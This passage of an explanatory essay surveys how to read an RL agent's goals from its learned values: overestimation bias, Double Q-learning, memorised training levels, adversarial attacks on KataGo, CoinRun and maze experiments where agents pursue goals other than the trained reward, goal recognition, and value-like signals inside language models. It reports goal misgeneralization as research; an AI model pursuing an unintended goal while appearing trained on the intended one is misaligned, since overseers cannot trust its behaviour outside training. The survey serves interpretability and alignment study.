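The problem is worse when values are large compared with rewards. If an agent earns 1 point per step forever and γ is 0.99, each state has a value of 100. A 1% error in a single value would then shift the inferred reward by about 1 point, which is as much as the real reward.

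Errors that many values share partly cancel. If every action value in the corridor were too high by 1, the recovered reward would be off by only 0.1 for ordinary moves, but by 1 for moves that end the episode. This may partly explain how Letcher and colleagues extracted an accurate model from the Reacher agent's inaccurate values, since P-learning depends on how consistent the values are with one another.

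When an agent overvalues every action in one state by the same amount, the false rewards have exactly the form of potential-based shaping. If both values at the corridor's start were too high by 20, the table would match that of the agent that earns 20 points for leaving. An observer could tell the two agents apart only by checking the rewards they received.

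## How far can learned values be wrong?

An agent's learned values are estimates, and in large environments some exceed the largest return the agent could earn. Even a small error creates false rewards when an observer inverts the Bellman equation. Errors also affect simpler ways of reading goals from the values, because they tend to be concentrated in the extreme values, which someone looking for goals would pick out.

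### The highest of several estimates

Suppose a state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but Q-learning's update uses the highest of the ten, which is 1.54 on average. With two actions that average would be 0.56, and with a hundred it would be 2.51.

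Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse this effect. If errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε and all n actions are equally good, they showed that the highest estimate is too high by an average of

ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

The overestimate disappears if the best action is so much better than the others that the errors can't change which action ranks highest. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected large overestimates in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and small ones in board games, where few are.

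A state can therefore look valuable just because it offers many equivalent moves. Suppose two states are both worth 5 and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. If one state has a single action, its estimated value averages 5. If the other has ten equally good actions, its estimated value averages 6.54. In the second state, the gap between the highest and lowest action estimates, which HIGHLIGHTS uses to measure importance, averages 3.08, although the choice of action makes no difference.

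Each update also passes the overestimate back to earlier states, where the next maximum adds to it. If every state had ten actions worth 0 and the errors were new at each update, the estimates would settle at about 14 with γ at 0.9, and at about 152 with γ at 0.99. Thrun and Schwartz saw a similar effect when they trained a simulated robot to reach a goal. The largest possible return was 1, but one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more.

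Q-learning overestimates values because it takes a maximum. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) confirmed this by adding zero-mean random noise to the values used in each update. Q-learning settled on values above the optimal ones, but the noise barely affected Sarsa, which does not take a maximum.

### Corrections that overshoot

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed learning two sets of action values from separate experiences. To update one set, the agent uses that set to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from the other set. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action that looks good by luck in one will usually not look as good in the other. In the example with ten worthless actions, the average estimate falls from 1.54 to 0.

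Using two sets of values can also underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same noise as before. With one set of values, the highest estimate averages 1.20. With two sets, the agent picks the worse action about 24% of the time and values it at 0 on average, so the overall average is 0.76.

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) overestimate action values too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) compared a DQN's estimates with the discounted returns its trained policy earned, and found overestimates in all 49 Atari games they tested. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the estimates rose steeply while the agent's scores fell. In *Pong*, the agent played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

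If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent's choices would not change. In practice the errors differ between states, so they can alter how the agent ranks states. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver's Double DQN reduces the problem by taking the chosen action's value from an older copy of the same network.

But the copy shares many of the network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated action values in all except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their method trains two sets of action values that share most of one network, and it reduced the overestimate in 42 games. When they used two separate networks, the values were often too low. That version also scored lower than the one with shared layers, so a designer who wants the highest-scoring agent may accept less accurate values.

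Similar errors appear in work from 2026. *QSIM* (2026) measured a large and growing overestimate in QMIX, a method for training teams of agents, on *StarCraft* combat tasks. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) compared methods on problems with many actions and found that Double Q-learning underestimated values while most of the others overestimated them. Changing one setting of the paper's own method could turn an underestimate into an overestimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises readers to ask what new bias each remedy introduces. Because the direction of the error can depend on the training method, someone reading an agent's values has reason to find out which method produced them.

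### Estimates learned from other estimates

Q-learning corrects each value using its estimate of the next state's value, a practice called *bootstrapping*. An update to a table changes only one entry, but an update to a neural network changes many values at once, possibly including the one it is using as a target.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with an example of two states and no rewards. A single number w sets both values, at w for the first state and 2w for the second, which follows it. The correct w is 0. Suppose that w starts at 1, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent updates only the first state. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so w rises to 1.08. This also raises the second state's value to 2.16, which makes the next target higher still. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200.

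The "deadly triad" in the title consists of bootstrapping, a network or formula that shares parameters between states, and *off-policy* learning, in which the agent learns about a different policy from the one that produced its experience. DQN combines all three. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained many variants of DQN on 57 Atari games to see how often its values diverged. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100.

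With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced values beyond that limit. Estimates often grew to over a million, but they never grew without bound and typically shrank back below 100. Runs with impossible values tended to score worse, but some Q-learning agents with values of around 1,000 still played reasonably well, which suggests that they ranked their actions roughly correctly. A comparison of actions within a state can therefore still be roughly right when errors make the size of the values meaningless.

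### Actions the agent has not tried

Even one untried action, still at its initial value, can change the result of an outlier test. Without the pit, the corridor's only outlier was the step through the door, with a z-score of 2.08. If the agent has never walked into the end wall in cell 1 with the key, the entry for that action is still 0 instead of 6.56. The entry's z-score is then −2.73, and the rule flags the action as something the agent avoids. The extra spread also lowers the z-score of the step through the door to 1.56, so the rule no longer flags the prize.

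Training a neural network also changes its values for untried actions, because it extrapolates to them from what it has learned elsewhere. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed how this can produce errors by fitting curves to exact values at a few sample points. A more flexible curve matched all the samples but was less accurate between them, and taking the maximum over ten such curves led to larger overestimates.

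Which errors last also depends on how the agent gathers experience. A greedy agent takes the actions it overvalues, so it has a chance to correct those values. If bad luck makes an action look worse than it is, the agent may never try it again. Some unusually low values in a trained agent's table may therefore come from a few unlucky attempts early in training.

### Why extreme values contain more error

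If all actions were equally good and the errors were normally distributed, the rule with λ = 2 would still flag about 4.6% of the pairs as outliers, all of them falsely.

When the true values do vary, an entry can be extreme because its true value is extreme, because its error is large, or both. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the rule flags those more than 2.83 from the mean. On average, error accounts for half of a flagged entry's distance from the mean. Only about a third of the flagged entries would also be outliers if the observer could apply the rule to the true values.

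Real errors may be smaller than this, and they depend on the values they distort. But any rule that selects the most extreme estimates will favour entries whose errors push them toward that extreme, as the maximum in Q-learning does. Selecting local maxima of state value has the same problem, since an overestimate can make an ordinary state's value appear higher than its neighbours'.

An observer can apply van Hasselt's remedy by using one agent's values to flag extreme state-action pairs, then checking the values of those pairs in a second agent trained separately in the same way. If the two agents' errors are independent, pairs flagged at 2.83 above the mean in the first agent will average only 1.41 above it in the second. Pairs that are extreme in both agents are better candidates for a goal.

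### Networks that memorise their training levels

A value network can also predict returns accurately during training for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) studied agents on *Procgen*, a set of games with procedurally generated levels. In one game, *Ninja*, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right.

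Raileanu and Fergus compared two levels that look equivalent at the start except for their backgrounds. The agent should go right in both, but it took 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With γ at 0.99, for example, the starting positions would have values of 7.94 and 6.11. The agent's surroundings on the opening screen don't show how long the level is, yet an agent trained on 200 levels gave the shorter one a higher value. They conclude that the agent must have memorised the levels, using details such as a black or blue background.

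Someone who read the values as preferences might conclude that this agent likes black backgrounds. Comparing the values with the returns in those levels would not expose the mistake, because rewards there did come sooner when the background was black.

Agents trained on more levels, up to 10,000, played new levels better but predicted returns less accurately. Raileanu and Fergus therefore moved the value estimate into a separate network, so that memorised details would not influence the policy. This improved play on new levels, but the value network still appeared to track how many steps remained in a training level. An observer who reads the value network may therefore find memorised levels even though the policy does not depend on them. The agent's advantage estimates showed no clear link to the number of steps remaining, which is another reason to compare actions within a state.

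In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) traces memorisation in deep reinforcement learning to the start of training, when the values the network is trained to match have little structure. Lyle proposes distillation as a remedy, where a new network is trained to copy the finished one. The new network never has to fit those early values.

### Lost games that looked won

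An agent that plays well can still have inaccurate values in unusual situations. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, estimates its chance of winning from each position, which is a state value for an agent rewarded only for winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent lost to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did so by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

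For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. Often the estimate dropped sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo learned its estimates from games against itself, so a high estimate early in the game might have been reasonable against an ordinary opponent. A high estimate in the last few moves is much harder to justify, because the capture was about to happen.

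KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the improved program never lost to the original opponent, but lost 92% of its games after they trained that opponent further. They also tested a program trained through nine rounds against new attacks and one with a different type of neural network, but opponents could still beat both with variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues suggest that programs trained by self-play may learn to judge the safety of groups of stones by a method that fails for rings.

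KataGo's errors reached nearly the full range of the scale, with near-certain victory predicted in games it lost. Its errors were much smaller when it played itself, so a test on those games would have missed the problem.

### Four ways to check a value

The easiest check is whether the values agree with one another. The prediction error that Sequeira and Gervasio record measures this after each move. Averaged over chance outcomes, it is called the *Bellman error*. If every Bellman error is 0 across the whole environment, the values are exact. But Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that a small Bellman error can go with a large error in the values. If Δ is the error in a value, then

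Bellman error = Δ(now) − γ × average Δ(next)

Value errors in the same direction at successive steps largely cancel in the Bellman error. At γ = 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average absolute value error from about 0.5 to 100.

Learned values can also be wrong when the agent lacks experience. Suppose the corridor agent's values start at 0 and it has never reached the prize or the pit. Every prediction error it has recorded is then 0, although the correct value of cell 3 with the key is 9.00.

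Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, using two methods for learning the values of a fixed policy. One method minimises the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trains the network towards targets that stay fixed for a while. The table shows results for the noisiest data, in which about half of the actions were random. It gives Bellman errors as mean squares and value errors as fractions of the average true value.

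| Robot | Bellman error, direct method | Value error, direct method | Bellman error, fitted | Value error, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

For every robot, the method with the much smaller Bellman error had less accurate values. The Bellman error was more useful for comparing networks trained by the same method on data from the policy itself, where it correlated strongly with the value error.

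Large prediction errors can also occur when the values are exact. If the corridor agent fails to grab the key half the time, each attempt will always produce a prediction error of about +0.60 or −0.60, because the agent cannot predict whether it will succeed.

Visit counts can rule out untried actions, but a high count does not show that a value is accurate. After six perfect runs in the corridor, the agent has made its first move six times, but that move's value is still 0.09 instead of 5.90. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that overestimates from noisy rewards can shrink slowly even as visits accumulate. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes how a frequently visited state's value can stay wrong because the agent does not visit the state that the update relies on.

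Training several networks separately and comparing their values can expose random errors, which usually differ between networks, but not errors that the networks share. Nagarajan and colleagues found that overestimates fell when two sets of values shared fewer layers and less data, so networks that share either are a poor check on each other. Even complete separation may not be enough, since people have used the ring attack to beat several Go programs from different developers.

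The most direct check is to run the agent and compare its learned values with the returns it earns, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver did. To check an action the agent would not choose, the observer has to force it once and then let the policy continue. If returns from that point have a standard deviation of 5, the average of 100 runs will have a standard error of 0.5. The check requires an environment that the observer can reset to the same state and a reward that the observer can measure.

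An average over many states can hide overestimates in some and underestimates in others, so the observer should test each flagged pair separately. The tests should also include levels and opponents that the agent did not meet in training. For example, the *Ninja* critic's preference for black backgrounds would show up as an error only on levels outside its 200 training levels.

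## Does the agent act on the values being read?

A Q-learner acts on its values, so editing one of them can change its behaviour. Suppose someone raised the trained corridor agent's value for moving right from cell 3 without the key from 4.78 to 6.00. The agent would go right at the start, because 6.00 is higher than the 5.90 for going left. In cell 4, where the values are unchanged, it would turn back, and so it would walk between the two cells forever.

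Agents with a separate actor and critic work differently. In PPO, the method that produced the Crafter agent, the training program uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's moves. In the simplest form of the method, the program calculates

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

for each move. If the result is positive, the move turned out better than the critic predicted, and the program makes the actor more likely to repeat it. With a correct critic, turning right at the corridor's start gives 0.9 × 5.31 − 5.90 = −1.12, so the actor becomes less likely to turn right there.

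Setting all the critic's estimates to 0 after training would not change the actor's six moves to the prize. So the negative values that often came just before the Crafter agent walked into lava did not cause it to do so, although the critic's estimates during training helped form that behavior.

The critic and the actor also learn different things, because the critic needs features that predict reward and the actor needs features that predict which move is best. If the prize in a game is always at the far right, a critic can do well by detecting the end of the level and an actor can do well by always going right, so neither has to detect the prize.

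### The coin, the wall and the way right

Langosco and colleagues tested this in the platform game CoinRun, where the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which also ends the episode. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places.

The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The coin did have some effect on its behavior, since the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

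To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues also made gradient saliency maps of the critic's estimates. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. A saw sometimes appeared to raise the value, which made the direction of the effect hard to interpret, so they looked only at its size. They acknowledge that, from the maps alone, the coin might still matter somewhat. The comparison of images with and without a coin is better evidence, because it changes the coin and measures the result.

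The researchers then made the end wall passable to see whether the actor was heading for the place the critic valued. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

The step through the wall is weaker evidence of a disagreement than what the agent did next. A state's value is often highest just before a reward, and in training the agent reached the coin by moving right at this point. A high value there is therefore compatible with one more step to the right. But this time no reward came, and the critic's estimates beyond the wall were lower. An actor that followed the critic would have gone back to the wall, and this one kept going. (The agent had never been past an end wall in training, so the critic's estimates there may not mean much in themselves.)

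An observer could therefore name three different goals for the same agent. The training reward was for the coin, the critic's value estimates were highest beside the wall, and the actor moved right. Someone who read only the critic would have correctly concluded that the agent had not learned to value the coin, but wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues point out that a difference between the actor and the critic could cause trouble even if the critic had learned the true value function. The critic could then rank every state correctly while the actor pursued a different goal.

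### Corners, colours and keys

Two maze experiments show that different goals can fit the same training. In the first, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse, to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In the second, they trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

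In the other maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. In the test, it could go to either a yellow gem or a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in the way. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so a designer who wanted the agent to seek lines could have used the same training mazes as one who wanted it to seek yellow things.

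Langosco and colleagues compared the actor with the critic only in CoinRun, so it is unclear what the critics valued in these mazes, or in the one where an agent rewarded for opening chests collected far more keys than it could use. In that maze, reading the critic might not have shown whether it valued keys apart from the chests they open. Keys were scarce during training, so each one let the agent open another chest, and even a critic that had learned only about chests should have given a high value to having a key.

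A better test would give the agent more keys than there were chests left to open. An extra key would then earn no reward, so a critic that still gave it a high value would have learned to value keys beyond their use. The agent's behaviour already shows this for the actor, because collecting the surplus keys delayed opening the last chests and so lowered its discounted return.

### How often training must tell two goals apart

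When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Placing it at random more often increased that likelihood further.

This 2% is not a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examined how often training has to include levels where pursuing the wrong goal reduces the agent's reward. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of levels are of this kind. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training run that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average return may produce that agent. The paper proves that this can happen whenever the share of such levels is small enough relative to how far below the best average training may end.

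As a remedy, the paper proposes training on the levels with the most *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has low regret on average but high regret in a maze where the cheese is far from the corner. The paper proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is below a small amount, its return stays within that amount of the best possible return, however often each level occurs.

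The experiments used three small gridworlds. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal unless enough levels distinguished the two goals. This took about 10% of levels in a version of the cheese maze and in a version of keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The most advanced one, which also edits levels to make new ones, succeeded in all three gridworlds with as little as 0.001%, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible return in each level.

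Usually no such program is available, so the method has to use the highest return the agent has achieved in that level so far. In keys and chests, an agent rarely opens many chests by luck when there are only three, so this figure can be much too low. In that case, the method did worse than ordinary training.

The paper suggests that future methods could use a value network to improve these estimates. But the CoinRun critic gave about the same estimates whether or not there was a coin, so a measure of regret based on its estimates might not show that the agent had missed the coin.

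### Inferring the goal from behaviour

If the critic and the actor can disagree, an observer may predict the agent better by watching its actions instead of reading its values. *Goal recognition* means using a record of an agent's actions to work out which of several goals it is pursuing. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) does this with the observer's action values rather than the agent's.

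Before watching the agent, the observer trains a separate Q-learner for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching that goal and 0 otherwise. The observer then compares the agent's recorded moves with each set of action values. With one measure, the observer adds up the values of the recorded moves and picks the goal with the highest total. With another, the observer turns each set of values into action probabilities and picks the goal under which the recorded moves are most typical.

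Amado and colleagues tested the method on a block-stacking task, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid, with ten problems in each and four candidate goals per problem. They trained each Q-learner for only 500 episodes. The table shows how often the true goal was among those the method picked. In the last column, the record also included two wrong moves and the two moves needed to correct them.

| Task | Measure | All moves seen | 10% seen | 50% seen, with a detour |
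|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Sum of values | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Blocks | Action probabilities | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Hanoi | Sum of values | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hanoi | Action probabilities | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Grid | Sum of values | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Grid | Action probabilities | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Picking one goal at random would succeed 25% of the time. The figures for the sum of values slightly overstate its performance, because in Hanoi it sometimes picked more than one goal. Still, the method often needed very few observations.

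Adding up the action values can go wrong in the corridor. Suppose the candidate goals are "get the key" and "reach the prize", each worth 10, and the observer has seen the agent go left from cell 3 and again from cell 2. Each move is the best one for both goals. The values of the two moves add up to 5.90 + 6.56 = 12.46 for the prize and 9.00 + 10.00 = 19.00 for the key, so the key scores higher only because it is closer. Under the other measure the goals tie, because each move has a probability of 0.55 for both. The observer cannot tell the goals apart until the agent picks up the key and turns round.

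The method assumes that the true goal is on the observer's list. If it isn't, the method still picks the candidate that fits best. The observer also needs to be able to train in the agent's environment, or in a good copy of it, and the agent has to pursue its goal fairly competently. In CoinRun, an observer whose list included "reach the coin", "touch the wall" and "go right" could not have told these goals apart using the training levels, where all three lead to nearly the same moves. The observer could have told them apart using levels with a moved coin or a passable wall.

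Langosco and colleagues' method for inferring a goal also tests whether the agent is pursuing any goal at all, which goal recognition does not do. It compares how well the agent's path fits a goal-seeking agent with how well it fits a fixed set of reactions to what lies directly ahead. In a simulated gridworld, the method assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-seeking to a policy that reliably went to the wrong place, and 7% to one that wandered at random until it came across a memorised route.

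Goal recognition doesn't require the observed agent to have any values. In an example from Amado and colleagues, a kitchen robot has to work out what a person is making so it can fetch the right utensils. The method finds the goal an agent acts towards, so it wouldn't show whether the agent's critic valued something else.

### What is there to read in a language model?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. The dynamics are deterministic, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text.

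The reward is harder to specify because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, text generation has no equivalent of winning a game. Developers therefore have to construct a reward from data. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, for instance, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

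When developers do this with PPO, they also train a critic, which estimates the final score from a partly written answer. An observer with access to the critic could read its values, but with the same caution as in CoinRun, because the finished model can write without the critic. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that learning values in a language model usually means adding new output layers, because this kind of learning is so different from the model's ordinary training.

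Other training methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), have no critic. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. The average is a rough state value for the prompt, but the training program calculates it outside the model and then discards it, so there is no table or value network to test for outliers.

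### Token scores as action values

Before producing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*, and converts the scores to probabilities. These scores determine the model's actions, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that they are action values.

The argument concerns agents that earn a bonus for acting unpredictably as well as their ordinary reward. For such an agent, the optimal policy does not always take the best action. It takes each action with probability

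π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σᵦ exp(Q(s,b)/β)

where β (beta) sets the size of the bonus and the sum covers all the available actions b. The value of the state is V(s) = β log Σᵦ exp(Q(s,b)/β), a smoothed version of the highest action value. A language model uses the same formula to turn its scores into probabilities, with the scores in place of Q. If we call the scores Q, the model is acting optimally on them.

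It remains to find a reward that makes these action values correct. Inverting the Bellman equation gives one. Without discounting, and leaving out a term for departing from the original model, it is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(next state)

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal action-value function for *some* reward. Their argument works for any scores, so even a network with random weights that produces gibberish acts optimally for some reward, namely one that favours that gibberish.

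Scores that produce the same behavior can imply different rewards. Suppose β is 1 and a model starts its answer with "yes" (score 2) or "no" (score 0). After "yes", it ends with a full stop or an exclamation mark, each with a score of 1. The state after "yes" has a value of 1.69, so the reward for writing "yes" is 2 − 1.69 = 0.31, and the reward for either mark is 1. Adding 10 to the scores of both marks leaves them equally likely, so the model behaves exactly as before, but the reward for "yes" becomes −9.69 and the reward for each mark becomes 11.

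An outlier test on the new scores would pick out the punctuation. Rafailov and colleagues show that this freedom amounts to potential-based shaping. Both versions give the whole answer a total reward of 1.31, so they rank complete answers the same way.

The paper mainly aims to explain direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. After DPO, the reward for a token is β times the difference between its log-probability in the trained model and in the original one. Adding the same amount to every score in a state doesn't change this measure, just as it doesn't change an advantage.

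Rafailov and colleagues tried the measure on a summary of an online post about a job interview. The correct summary described an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed these details to $250,000 and a management position, and the measure picked out the changed words, although training had used only people's judgements of whole summaries. They present this as a qualitative example and say larger studies are needed.

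They also had a model search for more probable answers instead of choosing one token at a time. When the search kept the five most probable partial answers at each step, a judge preferred the resulting summaries to the human-approved ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often. When it kept more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the judge liked them less. So even after preference training, the answers with the highest scores are not always the ones people want.

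These results are relevant to what preference training changed in a model, but they don't show that the model predicts future reward when it scores a token, as a Q-learner does when it values an action. That would be a better description of models trained in other ways. For example, *ShiQ* (2025) starts from the same idea but trains the scores to satisfy the Bellman equation for a given reward. Adding 10 to all the scores in one state would then break the equation at the previous step, so the overall level of the scores would be meaningful.

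### Recovering a reward from the scores

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the same inversion to models that have only learned to predict text. They call the result an *endogenous reward* and say that it is already present in any such model. For a complete answer, the shaping terms cancel and the total comes to

reward = α log P(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

where α plays the part of β. V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so ranking answers by this reward is the same as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them. In the yes-or-no example, "yes" with a full stop has a probability of 0.44. Its logarithm is −0.82, the prompt has a value of 2.13, and the total is again 1.31.

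The probability of an answer can still be a useful score. On RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the method was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-trained reward models. It did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but only slightly better than chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own endogenous reward, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

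This reward may not be the model's own. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the derivation assumes the training text came from near-optimal experts. The method therefore looks for a reward that would explain why those people wrote as they did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the experts' behaviour could not identify their true reward, so they prove only that the method compares answers well if the model imitates the experts closely. *LC-ERD* (2026) gets a reward it calls unique by choosing the smallest one that fits the data, but nothing in the data shows that the smallest is the right one.

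The reward also changes with the instructions. Li and colleagues gave the same model four different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and tested it on people's preferences about academic writing. The model agreed with those preferences 76.9% of the time with the academic prompt and 30.4% with the entertainment prompt. This makes it a flexible judge, but an observer would not find a goal here that the model keeps from one task to the next.

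Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own reward might strengthen its biases and reward itself for false or harmful statements that fit the patterns it has learned. For example, a common mistake can score higher than a true but unusual statement.

### Value-like signals inside the model

Other researchers look for values in a model's internal activity instead of its token scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 3 70B play a small game in its prompt. In each round, the model chose left or right twice, and only the second choice earned a reward. The prompt recorded the results of earlier rounds, so the model could improve without any change to its weights, and it often found the best pair of moves.

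A Q-learner predicted the model's choices better than an agent that cared only about the next reward. The researchers then used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, to look for the quantities a Q-learner would calculate. They found features that rose and fell with the Q-learner's action values. One feature tracked the Q-learner's prediction errors, with a correlation of 0.58. When they switched this feature off, the model played significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off a feature unrelated to the errors did not make the model play less like a Q-learner.

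This is good evidence that the model uses something like a prediction error to play the game. It is much weaker evidence about the model's own goals, because Demircan and colleagues had told it to maximise the reward. In their second experiment, the model only had to predict the moves of other agents, which were Q-learners crossing a grid. Its features again matched action values and prediction errors, and switching off four of those features made its predictions worse. These values belonged to the agents it was predicting, so a model can represent what is valuable to another agent.

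In a third experiment, which had no rewards, the model read a sequence of places from a random walk and predicted the next one. Its features matched the errors of a method that learns which places to expect in future, and switching off the best-matching feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. So a signal that resembles a reward-prediction error may have nothing to do with reward. Demircan and colleagues add that they trained their autoencoders separately for each task and that other language models still need testing.

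Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied language models solving problems. They define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will finish it correctly. A small network could estimate this value from fewer than 1% of the units in one layer, even before the model had written anything. They call these units *value neurons*.

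To test whether the units matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. In the four layers they tried, a mathematics model's accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, but only to 74.6% when they chose the units at random. In another test, zeroing value neurons harmed reasoning much more than the recall of facts. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected units may overlap with units with unusually large activity, which could matter for other reasons.

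These units are closer to a critic than the token scores are, because they help predict a future result. But Xu and colleagues chose that result in advance by training their network to predict correct answers. A model could estimate its chance of success equally well on a task it had no tendency to pursue. The zeroing experiment doesn't settle whether the units reflect a goal, because it made the model worse at mathematics without turning it towards a different aim. A better test would be to raise the signal for one of two outcomes and check whether the model then chose that outcome more often.
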